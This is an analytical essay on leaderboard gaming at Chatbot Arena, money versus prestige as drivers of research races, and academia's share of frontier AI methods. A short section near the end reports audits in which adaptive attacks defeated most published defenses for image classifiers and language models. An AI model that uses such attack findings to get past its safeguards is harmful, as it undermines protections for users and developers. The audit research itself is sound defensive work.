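Estimates differ on how much testing several variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues report two results from their simulation that cannot both be right, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants and a gain of about 50 from testing 20. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

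Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them.

Two trials by the Cohere team show both effects. The team submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

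Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defense, since a variant that wins enough votes really is more popular. But a developer who tests many variants can also outrank a competitor who tests only one, even if the competitor's models are better on average. Singh and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation.

### Unequal access to data

Developers can also learn from the questions people ask on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of this data and Google 19.2 percent, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 percent in total. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons. The highest daily share for any model from Reka, a start-up, was 3.3 percent.

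Old questions are useful because people repeat them. About 7 percent of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much the data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. A language model judged their answers to 500 difficult Arena questions against those of an older Meta model. The last column shows the three versions' scores on a standard exam of school and professional subjects.

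| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The models became much better at answering Arena's questions but no better at the exam. Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had chosen the 500 questions because results on them usually match Arena's own ranking very closely. That match may be looser for models trained on Arena data, so the experiment is better evidence that the data helps than of how much it helps.

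### What Arena changed

Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere learned that others were testing several variants only after it complained about another matter in November 2024. They found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect the laboratories did not know they could run them.

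Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. Arena objected to the critics' figure of 8.8 percent for the share of open models and gave 40.9 percent instead. The critics' figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, their total is 38.6 percent.

Arena has since tightened some rules. Under its April 2026 policy, the score of a model tested before release stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. These votes should remove most of the luck, much as Kaggle's private test data do. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially retired only 47.

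Under Arena's 2026 policy, developers may still test several variants and withdraw any of them before release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time, but the policy does neither.

### The ranking in November 2026

According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese news site IT之家, Google held the first three places in the week of November 16. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, and the model in tenth place had 1501.

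These gaps are so small that, by Arena's formula, the leader would win only about 53 percent of its votes against the model in seventh place. Small advantages therefore matter. Even the 11 points that Arena concedes private testing can add would have lifted the tenth model to fourth place, although the rule on fresh votes should now prevent most of that gain.

Developers may have other ways to move up. The formula gives each model a single strength score, so a model that does unusually well against one opponent gains if it meets that opponent more often. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined the effect of adding ten copies of the opponent that most helps a model's ranking to a leaderboard based on people's preferences. Models rose by up to 15 places, though more often by one to seven.

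### Why the contest may never settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use game theory to ask whether developers would ever stop preparing specially for a benchmark. In their model the benchmark's designer moves first, by deciding how to test and score the entries. Each developer then decides how much effort to spend on raising its score on that benchmark alone, for instance by training on similar questions. Its payoff is

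the reward for its rank − the cost of its extra effort.

The contest settles if no developer can do better by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that if the contest settles, nobody makes any extra effort and the ranking matches the models' real ability. But it cannot settle if, anywhere on the leaderboard, moving up one place costs less than it brings in:

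c(e) < R(r−1) − R(r).

Here R(r) is the reward for rank r, e is the least effort that would lift the model at rank r by one place, and c(e) is the cost of that effort.

Suppose model A is better than model B, B's developer could close the gap with 4 units of effort, and first place is worth 10 units more than second. If neither developer makes any effort, B's developer gains by putting in slightly more than 4 units. A's developer then puts in a little to retake the lead, B's developer puts in more, and this continues until B's developer would need more than 10 units to lead and gives up. A's developer can then stop, and the contest begins again. If first place were worth only 3 units more than second, B's developer would never start.

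Leaderboard designers usually cannot change how much a high rank is worth, so Chen and colleagues propose making it harder for one model to overtake another. Under their rule, called tune-before-test, the designer trains every model on the same data for the task before scoring it. Further training then improves scores less, so developers gain little by preparing specially for the test. In an experiment with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking without this rule. After the designer had trained every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken about 385,000 extra steps. Both figures come from curves fitted to the results, so the second is a rough estimate.

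The proof assumes that developers know how good their rivals' models are and that luck does not affect scores. It also excludes developers who choose their effort at random, which can let some contests reach a stable outcome. The remedy would be difficult to use on Arena, where people can ask anything and many companies do not hand over their models.

Chen and colleagues do not assume that anyone makes a profit. They mention users, attention and reputation as possible rewards, and their result holds for any reward as long as the gain from a higher rank is worth more than the resources needed to reach it. In theory, then, prestige alone could drive such a race, which is the strong form of the claim about racing without profit. The model cannot show that real prestige is worth enough to do so.

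It does suggest that a small prize would be enough where leads are tiny, like the one Oh found on a leaderboard of exam questions, because they take little effort to overturn. Reviewers who reject any paper that doesn't set a record also widen the gap in reward between first and second place, as a large market does for companies.

### Companies and academics compared

Like many academic researchers, companies on Arena have tried many versions and shown the best score. Arena's rules allow private testing, whereas Baidu had to evade ImageNet's limit on submissions.

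Companies also have far more resources than university laboratories, few of which could build 27 variants of a leading language model and have the public compare them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 percent of Arena's data, 68 times as much as Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI combined.

Companies also risk a milder penalty on Arena than in academic competition. ImageNet's organizers asked Baidu to stay away for a year, and ICML rejected hundreds of papers over their authors' conduct as reviewers. If a company releases a different model from the one it tested on Arena before release, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the public version. Meta drew criticism in April 2025 because the Llama 4 model near the top of the ranking was an experimental version, not the one it had released.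 Bad publicity may hurt a company more than removal does. A longer ban would also hurt Arena, since a ranking without a major company's models is less useful and that company might be a customer.

Academics do this kind of gaming too, so it does not require commercial competition. But the comparison cannot show how much the profit motive adds, because Arena and academic benchmarks also differ in their rules, resources and type of test, and the people who build models at companies want prestige as well as sales.

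Comparing products within a company comes closer to isolating the profit motive, but the evidence is limited and mixed. Meta ran the most private tests before releasing Llama 4, which people could download free, so selling the model directly was not its main goal. Google used most of its private tests for Gemini, which it sells, and only one for Gemma, which it gives away. However, Meta had commercial reasons to want Llama widely used, and the difference in testing may only reflect which models each company was about to release in those three months.

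## Careers, pay and funding: whether academic prestige can be separated from money

Unlike companies on Arena, most university researchers have no products to sell, but a researcher's reputation can still bring in money through a better job, a grant or a cash bonus. The main objection to the idea of racing without profit is that researchers want prestige for the money it brings, which would make a race for prestige indirectly a race for money.

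### Where new doctorates go

About 21 percent of new AI PhD graduates in North America took jobs in industry in 2004, compared with almost 70 percent in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has figures up to 2024 for the United States and Canada.

| Year | Into industry | Into academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
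| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The shares also count the few who joined governments, but leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or hard to classify.

Stanford HAI argues that the recent fall in industry's share of these graduates challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. But companies hired slightly more of them in 2024 than in 2022. Industry's share fell because the number of graduates rose by 80, and academia accounted for 66 of that increase. The fall may also have been temporary. In the Computing Research Association (CRA) survey of computing departments, industry's share of all new computing doctorates from American universities fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then recovered to 61.4 percent in 2025.

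About two in three students who finish a doctorate in AI go to work for a company, and they presumably know this while they are writing papers. That makes money a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that students chase records to earn a higher salary. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, asked 254 recent AI doctoral graduates why they had chosen to study in the United States. Future job opportunities were a top reason for 48 percent, and the quality of the education for 82 percent. The question was about choosing a country, so the answers are only indirect evidence of why people write papers.

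### What a reputation is worth

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for researchers in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 for those in universities, in 2015 dollars.

Akcigit and colleagues also followed people who changed jobs. Three years after leaving academia for industry, researchers earned 63 percent more, relative to similar researchers who had moved between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the gain was 23 percent.

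These records end in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had cofounded a start-up. A typical student will earn far less, but such offers could still affect how students behave if they overestimate their chances of getting one.

Prestige does seem to attract offers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Sanders and Schneier report from this study that researchers about five years into their careers, with some of the most cited work, were 100 times more likely to leave in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in career length as well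 as citations, so the figure overstates the effect of citations alone. It also comes from a statistical model, and companies may be hiring for talent they would have noticed without the citations.

Most academic AI researchers stay in academia. According to Akcigit and colleagues, about 3.4 percent left for industry each year by the early 2020s, up from 2.2 percent around 2010. Among those under 40, the rate was 6.6 percent in 2021. If it stayed there, about 29 percent of young researchers would leave within five years. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that most AI doctoral students can choose between academia, technology and finance, so some of those who stay must be turning down better pay. But the employment records do not include declined offers, so they cannot show how many researchers gave up money to stay.

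Researchers who stay at a university can also earn money elsewhere. In 2017–2021, 11.5 percent of academic AI researchers held more than one job, and secondary jobs in industry provided 7.6 percent of the group's earnings. Both figures are probably too low, because the records miss most consulting work. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* describes professors who have joined Google or Anthropic while on leave from their universities. The companies offer them better pay and sometimes stock options, along with data, computing power and a chance to work on an important problem, so the professors themselves might struggle to tell which of these persuaded them.

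### Researchers who accept less pay

Sanders and Schneier cite studies showing that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. So researchers appear to accept less money for the right to publish, which is hard to explain if they care only about their salary.

Accepting lower pay in order to publish is easier to explain if researchers are thinking about a later salary. Suppose one job pays $200,000 and forbids publication, and a similar one pays $160,000 and allows it. A researcher who takes the second job gives up $200,000 over five years. If the publications then raise their pay by $40,000 a year, they recover the money in another five years, ignoring interest. A researcher aged 30 could sensibly make that choice purely for the money, but one aged 63 could not.

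Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved to industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents. These researchers may have written papers mainly to get the job, but it is equally possible that their new employers did not allow them to publish or that they were too busy.

### Cash for papers

A university can also turn prestige into money directly by paying a bonus for each publication. *Publish or impoverish* (Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu, 2017) studied such schemes at 100 Chinese universities. The rewards ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, and averaged about $44,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* in 2016.

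In February 2020 the Chinese government told universities to stop basing rewards directly on counts of indexed journal papers, but several still directly fund papers at top-ranked conferences. The students who reacted angrily to the appeal for slow research were worried about the use of papers in admissions, which the change left in place.

Quan, Chen and Shu studied journals, so their figures are weak evidence of what a machine learning paper earned. But the bonus schemes show that a race can involve personal income without any company making a profit. Universities paid the bonuses because papers raised their standing, so even a professor who rushed out a paper for the money was being paid because institutions were competing for status.

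### The argument that score tables serve companies

Some critics argue more broadly that the motives of individual researchers matter less than who benefits from the way the field measures success. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) make this argument about computational linguistics in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*. They counted the experimental results in the 50 most cited papers of each year from 2014 to 2023. About three-quarters of the recent papers contained between 100 and 300 results, and some had as many as 1,000.

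Their argument starts from the expectation that a paper must beat its rivals. If only winners get published, the claim to have won becomes meaningless. High scores still help companies sell products by ranking them ahead of the competition. These scores now come mostly from large models, which are expensive, and the companies that profit from them can afford to build larger ones. Because researchers use the same scores to judge scientific progress, the companies that lead the market also come to lead the science. Conferences then become places for companies to display their products and recruit staff, and research becomes a "networking filter" that leads academics to careers in technology.

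Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis estimate who sponsors ACL's conferences and who gets cited at them. Nearly all the major sponsors over the decade were companies, led by Meta, Google and Amazon with 7 to 8 percent of the estimated sponsorship each. ACL's treasurer did not answer their request for the actual donations, so they worked from sponsorship tiers, counting each tier as half the one above it. They also estimate that 19 organizations account for about a third of citations, with Google and Meta at the top. They credited papers to the places where authors work now, so a paper someone wrote as a student before joining Google would count for Google, which exaggerates the companies' share.

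In what they call an opinion piece, they argue that researchers who opt out of the competition damage their own publication records and job prospects. They also say that changing the field needs no "organized collective action", only a modest change in how individuals read, write and review. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if opting out harms careers as much as they describe, few people will do it alone. Alexander described this kind of trap and thought the remedy they offer would fail.

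In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who cofounded the AI Now Institute, argued that recent advances in AI depend on data and computing power that a few large companies control. She compared the companies' influence on universities to that of the American military during the Cold War. Academics who need a company's resources have a reason not to criticize it, even if they aren't greedy and simply want to do the research that their field considers important. Universities are furthest behind companies in computing power.

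For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019. They identified 59 values that authors used to justify or praise their work. The most common were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harms. The papers' ties to large technology companies grew between the two periods.

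This count shows what successful papers emphasize, but not that companies are the reason. Performance and efficiency are useful to a business, but also to a scientist who wants to know whether a method works. Novelty and building on past work are traditional academic values. A better test would compare the values stressed in papers with and without company ties, including papers from before companies became important.

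Government funders and university researchers set up the early benchmarks, and companies joined a competition for scores that already existed. Companies may well have made it harder to leave, since they bring more money and larger models and hire the people who do well.

Academic research habits remain partly distinct from commercial ones. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared how academic and company researchers publish papers and code, starting from about 9,000 papers in four areas of AI. Purely academic studies were still the most common and differed markedly from those with company authors. Mixed teams leaned towards the companies' practices, and their papers and code did better. Companies may have changed how their partners work, or chosen partners who already worked that way.

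Academics also have reason to follow a company's lead because its support is valuable. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with funding from large technology companies get more citations. An academic who wants only recognition therefore has a reason to seek company money. However, the companies may be good at picking promising work, so the funding may not be the cause of the extra citations.

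### Races without an AI industry

Scientists fought over credit long before there was an AI industry. In the early eighteenth century Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each claimed to have invented calculus. Newton had a large income from his post at the Royal Mint, so he had no financial need to win. He was also president of the Royal Society, and he secretly wrote much of the 1712 report in which a committee of the society ruled in his favor. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that in many such disputes the rivals' friends and followers did most of the fighting, often with nothing to gain themselves. He concluded that scientists treat credit as a right as well as an advantage.

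Scientists could earn money from their reputations in those days too. In 1610 Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family, and soon afterwards he became a salaried philosopher at their court. The old disputes are therefore good evidence that scientists race without technology companies, but weaker evidence that they race without money. Newton's case comes closest to showing a race without money, but he was unusually combative.

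Fields with more modest commercial pay also have races. Structural biologists rush, though few of them work for companies, and scientists in general gain much less pay by leaving academia than AI researchers do. The AI industry's salaries are therefore probably not necessary for a race, though they could make one worse. Nobody has a measure of corner-cutting that can be used to compare the two fields.

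A third reply is that tenured professors keep competing after their jobs are secure. The busiest submit dozens of papers to a single conference, far more than anyone needs to keep a post. This is consistent with a love of status, but professors would behave much the same without it. Tenure does not protect all of their income, since many American professors draw part of their pay from grants and some have second jobs in industry. Their students also need publications to find work, so a professor with no ambition left might submit just as many papers out of a sense of duty. Adding one's name to a student's paper also takes much less effort than writing one.

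### Three claims about money

People who say that academics race without profit may mean that no company's profit is at stake, that no researcher's personal income is at stake, or that market forces play no part. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

Academic machine learning reasonably supports the claim that races can happen with no company's profit at stake. In 2020, 62 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had no author from a company. Audits have found weak baselines and exaggerated gains in small areas such as feature selection, which has no leaderboard for companies to top. The claim fits the famous benchmarks less well. Across 20 common benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent from 2020 onward. A university team trying to beat those records is competing with companies, even if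 it has no commercial interest itself.

Most researchers have personal income at stake. Students' papers affect which jobs they can get, and some universities have paid for papers outright. Tenured professors near retirement have the least income at stake. The strong form of "racing without profit" can be tested cleanly only if no personal income depends on the research. But income can be at stake without being the motive. A student may want to impress other researchers and be pleased that doing so also leads to a good salary.

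Market forces play a part in state-of-the-art chasing. Salaries influence who stays in academia, and companies pay for conferences, supply computing power and write many of the papers whose results reviewers expect others to beat. Even without companies, there would be a job market in which universities compete for professors and professors compete for posts. The argument that researchers can race without profit should therefore not rest on the claim that market forces are absent, and a modest version of the argument doesn't need that claim.

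### What would separate the motives

The best data would show how the same kind of researcher behaves when money changes and prestige does not. China's 2020 instruction to universities to stop paying cash bonuses for papers offers one chance to observe this. If the bonuses caused researchers to rush, papers from universities that had paid large bonuses should have become more careful after the payments stopped, compared with papers from universities that had paid little. If prestige was the main cause, little should have changed. Anyone making this comparison would have to check that the bonuses ended and that universities did not replace them with promotions.

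The rise in AI salaries after 2012 could help separate the effects of money and prestige, because pay grew much faster in some areas of computer science than in others. If money drives the race, authors should have taken less care over baselines in the areas where pay rose fastest, and the same authors should have taken more care between 2022 and 2024, when companies hired a smaller share of graduates. However, companies also made research in those areas faster and more expensive, so a change in quality would not necessarily be due to pay.

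A simpler test is to compare researchers at different career stages. If researchers in industry accept lower pay for the right to publish only because it improves their next job, the pay cut they accept should shrink as they approach retirement. If it stays at around 20 percent for people on their last contract, they value publication for its own sake. For academics, one could compare how carefully professors tune their baselines shortly before and after tenure, provided they ran the experiments themselves.

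Akcigit and colleagues have data on the pay, age, employers and publications of thousands of researchers, but no measure of the papers' quality. The audits of recommender systems and metric learning assess quality, but they cover only a few dozen papers and include no information about the researchers' prospects. Finding out how much of the race is about money will probably require combining the two kinds of record, which will be difficult because the employment data are confidential and careful audits are slow.

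## Academic methods in frontier models: how much academic racing adds to AI risk

Universities do not train frontier models, so academic racing can affect the most capable AI systems only indirectly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these models, identified none from a university that year.

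### What a university can train

Most AI training runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data center chips, and 85 percent had no budget for renting computing power online.

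Since then academics seem to have gained better chips but not many more of them. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected hardware details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences for *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. In 2025 the median setup could do 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s, the generation before the H100. Only 11.7 percent of papers used nine or more GPUs. About half of that year's papers gave too little detail to count, and the figures include company authors, who tend to have more hardware.

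Papers can also understate how many GPUs the research used. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked first authors about 140 papers on large general-purpose models, and 46 percent had used more GPUs than their paper stated.

The gap is far too large for such errors to matter. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Four A100s running at full speed would need about 2,500 years for 10²⁶ operations. A model that took a hundredth as many would still take them 25 years.

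Some academics get more computing power through joint projects and student internships, which give them access to company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation. Swiss universities were due to share 10,000 H100s, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

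### Thirty-six methods in two open models

Companies can still use ideas that came from universities. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each was used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers described their training in detail.

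For each method, Barnett estimated the number of operations needed to train every model in the original paper and added them up. He also worked out how fast the hardware was. One of the methods is the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. They used one machine with eight GPUs, and their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Four A100s could do that in about nine hours at full speed.

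A quarter of the methods took almost no operations to develop, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be tested in a few trial steps. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, since testing a way to split work across hundreds of GPUs requires hundreds of GPUs.

Barnett then estimated that a legal limit of eight H100s would have prevented the development of only about half of the methods. This figure is rough because his list gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 methods. Of these, 14 fall within the limit, so the share of all 36 that fit is between 39 percent, if none of the other 13 do, and 75 percent, if all of them do. His estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

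A method that is cheap to develop may come from a company rather than a university. By Barnett's classification, companies developed 29 of the 36 methods and universities developed seven.

| University method | Date | Hardware (trillion operations per second) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | 5 | Gives groups of threads on a GPU different jobs |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 23 | Splits text into common pieces of words |
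| AdamW | 2017 | 329 | Adjusts the model during training |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 149 | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 2,540 | Speeds up the comparison of words |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | 400,000 | Splits long texts across many chips |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | not stated | Ends training on the best text |

Even among the 14 methods that fit within eight H100s, only five came from universities. But academics write far more papers than companies do. About three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues counted had an academic senior author. Most of those papers were about using or adapting existing models, and only 13 percent focused on pretraining.

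Universities' share of about 19 percent may be somewhat low. Companies tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods listed for its model. Without those five, the academic share rises to 23 percent. Barnett also had to assign each method to one sector, although many teams were mixed. He counts LLM.int8(), a way of storing a model's numbers more compactly, as a company method, but its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington. He counts context parallelism as an academic method, but few universities could supply the hardware it used, equal to about 400 H100s.

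Academics will probably contribute less to pretraining. The hardware used to develop new methods grew about 2.1-fold a year in Barnett's data, while the hardware used in language-processing papers grew about 1.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical new method would take about 1,000 H100s, while the median language-processing paper would use the equivalent of about six.

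Small experiments can also miss good ideas. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Four A100s could do the first run in a day, but the second would take them 250 years. In the small run, an academic would see a gain of 10 percent, which could easily come from luck or a poorly tuned baseline.

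### FlashAttention

When a transformer processes a text, it compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others, a step called attention. For a text of 8,000 tokens, a full table of comparisons has 64 million entries. A simple program writes this table to the GPU's large, slow memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention gets the same result faster by calculating the table in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory and discarding each block after using it.

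Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published FlashAttention in May 2022. They used hardware about as fast as eight A100s, which a well-equipped university laboratory could have. Meta used the method for Llama 3, released in 2024. FlashAttention also helps researchers with few GPUs, and Khandelwal and colleagues used it when they tested how quickly academics could train small models.

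But company researchers were already working on the same problem. In December 2021 Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google published a way to calculate attention piece by piece, which saves memory, and Barnett lists their method among those in Llama 3. Stanford's FlashAttention improved on it mainly by saving time as well. Without FlashAttention, someone at a company might well have made the same improvement, though it is impossible to say how soon.

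### Direct preference optimization

After pretraining, companies teach a model to give answers that people like. In the older method, the developer first trains a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then trains the main model by trial and error, rewarding answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a second model.

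It uses the same formula as Chatbot Arena. Let r be how many times more likely the model is to give an answer now than before this training began. In the simplest version of DPO, the model's implied probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

r_A / (r_A + r_B).

Before training, both values are 1 and the probability is 50 percent. If the model becomes twice as likely to give A and half as likely to give B, the probability is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. Training raises this probability for the answers that people chose. The full version adds a setting that controls how far the model may move from where it started.

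Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023, after testing it on models with up to six billion parameters. Meta adopted it for Llama 3 within about a year. Meta reported that DPO took less compute than the older kind of training and worked better, especially for following instructions.

Barnett's count covers only pretraining and so omits DPO, which means universities may have contributed more than the count shows. However, Google researchers published a similar method, SLiC-HF, in the same month as DPO. As with FlashAttention, academic work reached a leading model quickly, but a company was close behind or slightly ahead.

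### Benchmarks and trained people

Universities also supply many of the benchmarks on which companies compete. A good benchmark can speed up progress by showing which methods work, as the 2012 ImageNet contest did, but making a benchmark is different from chasing a record on it.

Large companies also have their own measures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Anthropic has its own version of an index that combines many tests. If academics stopped publishing records, these companies would lose little that they need to build models.

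Universities' most important contribution to companies is probably trained people, since most new AI PhDs go into industry. Companies would hire these graduates even if academics weren't racing to publish, but the race may change how many students enter the field and what they learn. For instance, students may learn to neglect their baselines, since an academic may get a publication out of a false improvement. Companies have a strong reason to correct this habit, because building a large model around a false improvement wastes a lot of money.

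### Safety research that fails under attack

Racing can also add to risk by making safety research less reliable, even when it doesn't speed anything up. The clearest evidence concerns defenses, methods meant to stop people from tricking an AI system. A researcher who proposes a defense has to test it against attacks, and a weak attack makes the defense look better than it is, just as a badly tuned baseline does for a new method.

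In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR that year, all meant to protect image-recognition programs from slightly altered pictures. They designed attacks for each defense and defeated six completely and one partly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, did the same for 12 defenses of language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

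Company researchers wrote some of these papers too, and neither audit compared authors under more and less pressure to publish. The failures could also come from inexperience, since the inventor of a defense may lack the skills to attack it. The failures would add to the danger from frontier models only if a developer relied on a faulty defense without attacking it first.

A greater loss may be that academics do less independent checking. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that research groups without large-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their systems. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research and countering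 private interests. Both papers make general arguments and do not measure how much checking universities do. If they are right, a race for new methods draws academics away from the work that companies are least likely to do well.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms

The effect of academic racing on the speed of AI also depends on how much progress comes from algorithmic innovation, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Older figures suggest a share of about 40 percent. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, which is equivalent to about 1.6 doublings of compute. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable models grows about 5.3-fold a year, or 2.4 doublings.

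Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts the share higher, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He has data that outsiders lack, and outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used for Claude models, which would make algorithms look less important than they were. But he also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because people need it to discover and test algorithms.

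Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Barnett did not study such training, so his count cannot show how much of it companies learned from universities.

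### Six days a year, or six weeks

These figures allow a rough test of Yudkowsky's claim that researchers who publish for status use up the time left before AGI. The share of each year's progress that would disappear if academics stopped racing is

academia's share of algorithmic progress × the part of that share owed to racing × algorithms' share of all progress.

The table gives some illustrative values.

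| Illustration | Academia's share | Part owed to racing | Algorithms' share | Progress lost | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | one third | one half | 1.7% | 6 |
| Barnett's count | 19% | one third | one half | 3.2% | 12 |
| High | 50% | one half | one half | 12.5% | 46 |
| High, with algorithms dominant | 50% | one half | 80% | 20% | 73 |

The low figure for academia is plausible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

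(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If academics had as much labor as the leading companies but 1 percent of their compute, they would make 0.01^0.45, or about 13 percent, as much progress as the companies, which is 11 percent of the combined total. This is only a rough check, because the model describes work inside a single company. The model also counts AI as part of labor, so academia's share will probably fall as companies use AI for more of their research, unless academics gain as much from the same tools.

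Nobody has measured how much of machine learning's academic output is owed to racing. In Hill and Stein's experiment, structural biologists expected a project to take 11 months with a rival and 17 without one. If researchers start a new project as soon as they finish the last one, removing the rivals would cut their output by about a third. Records of actual projects suggest a smaller cut, since Hill and Stein attributed about four months to competition, roughly a fifth of a typical project.

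The high figures are harder to defend. For academia to provide half of algorithmic progress, its seven methods would have to contribute as much as the companies' 29, which include the transformer. DPO and other methods used after pretraining could raise the academic share, but probably not to half.

### Rediscovery and wasted work

Without academic papers, companies would still have found many of the methods they took from universities, only later. The calculation assumes they would never have found any of them. If they would soon have found half, the low estimate falls from six days to about three.

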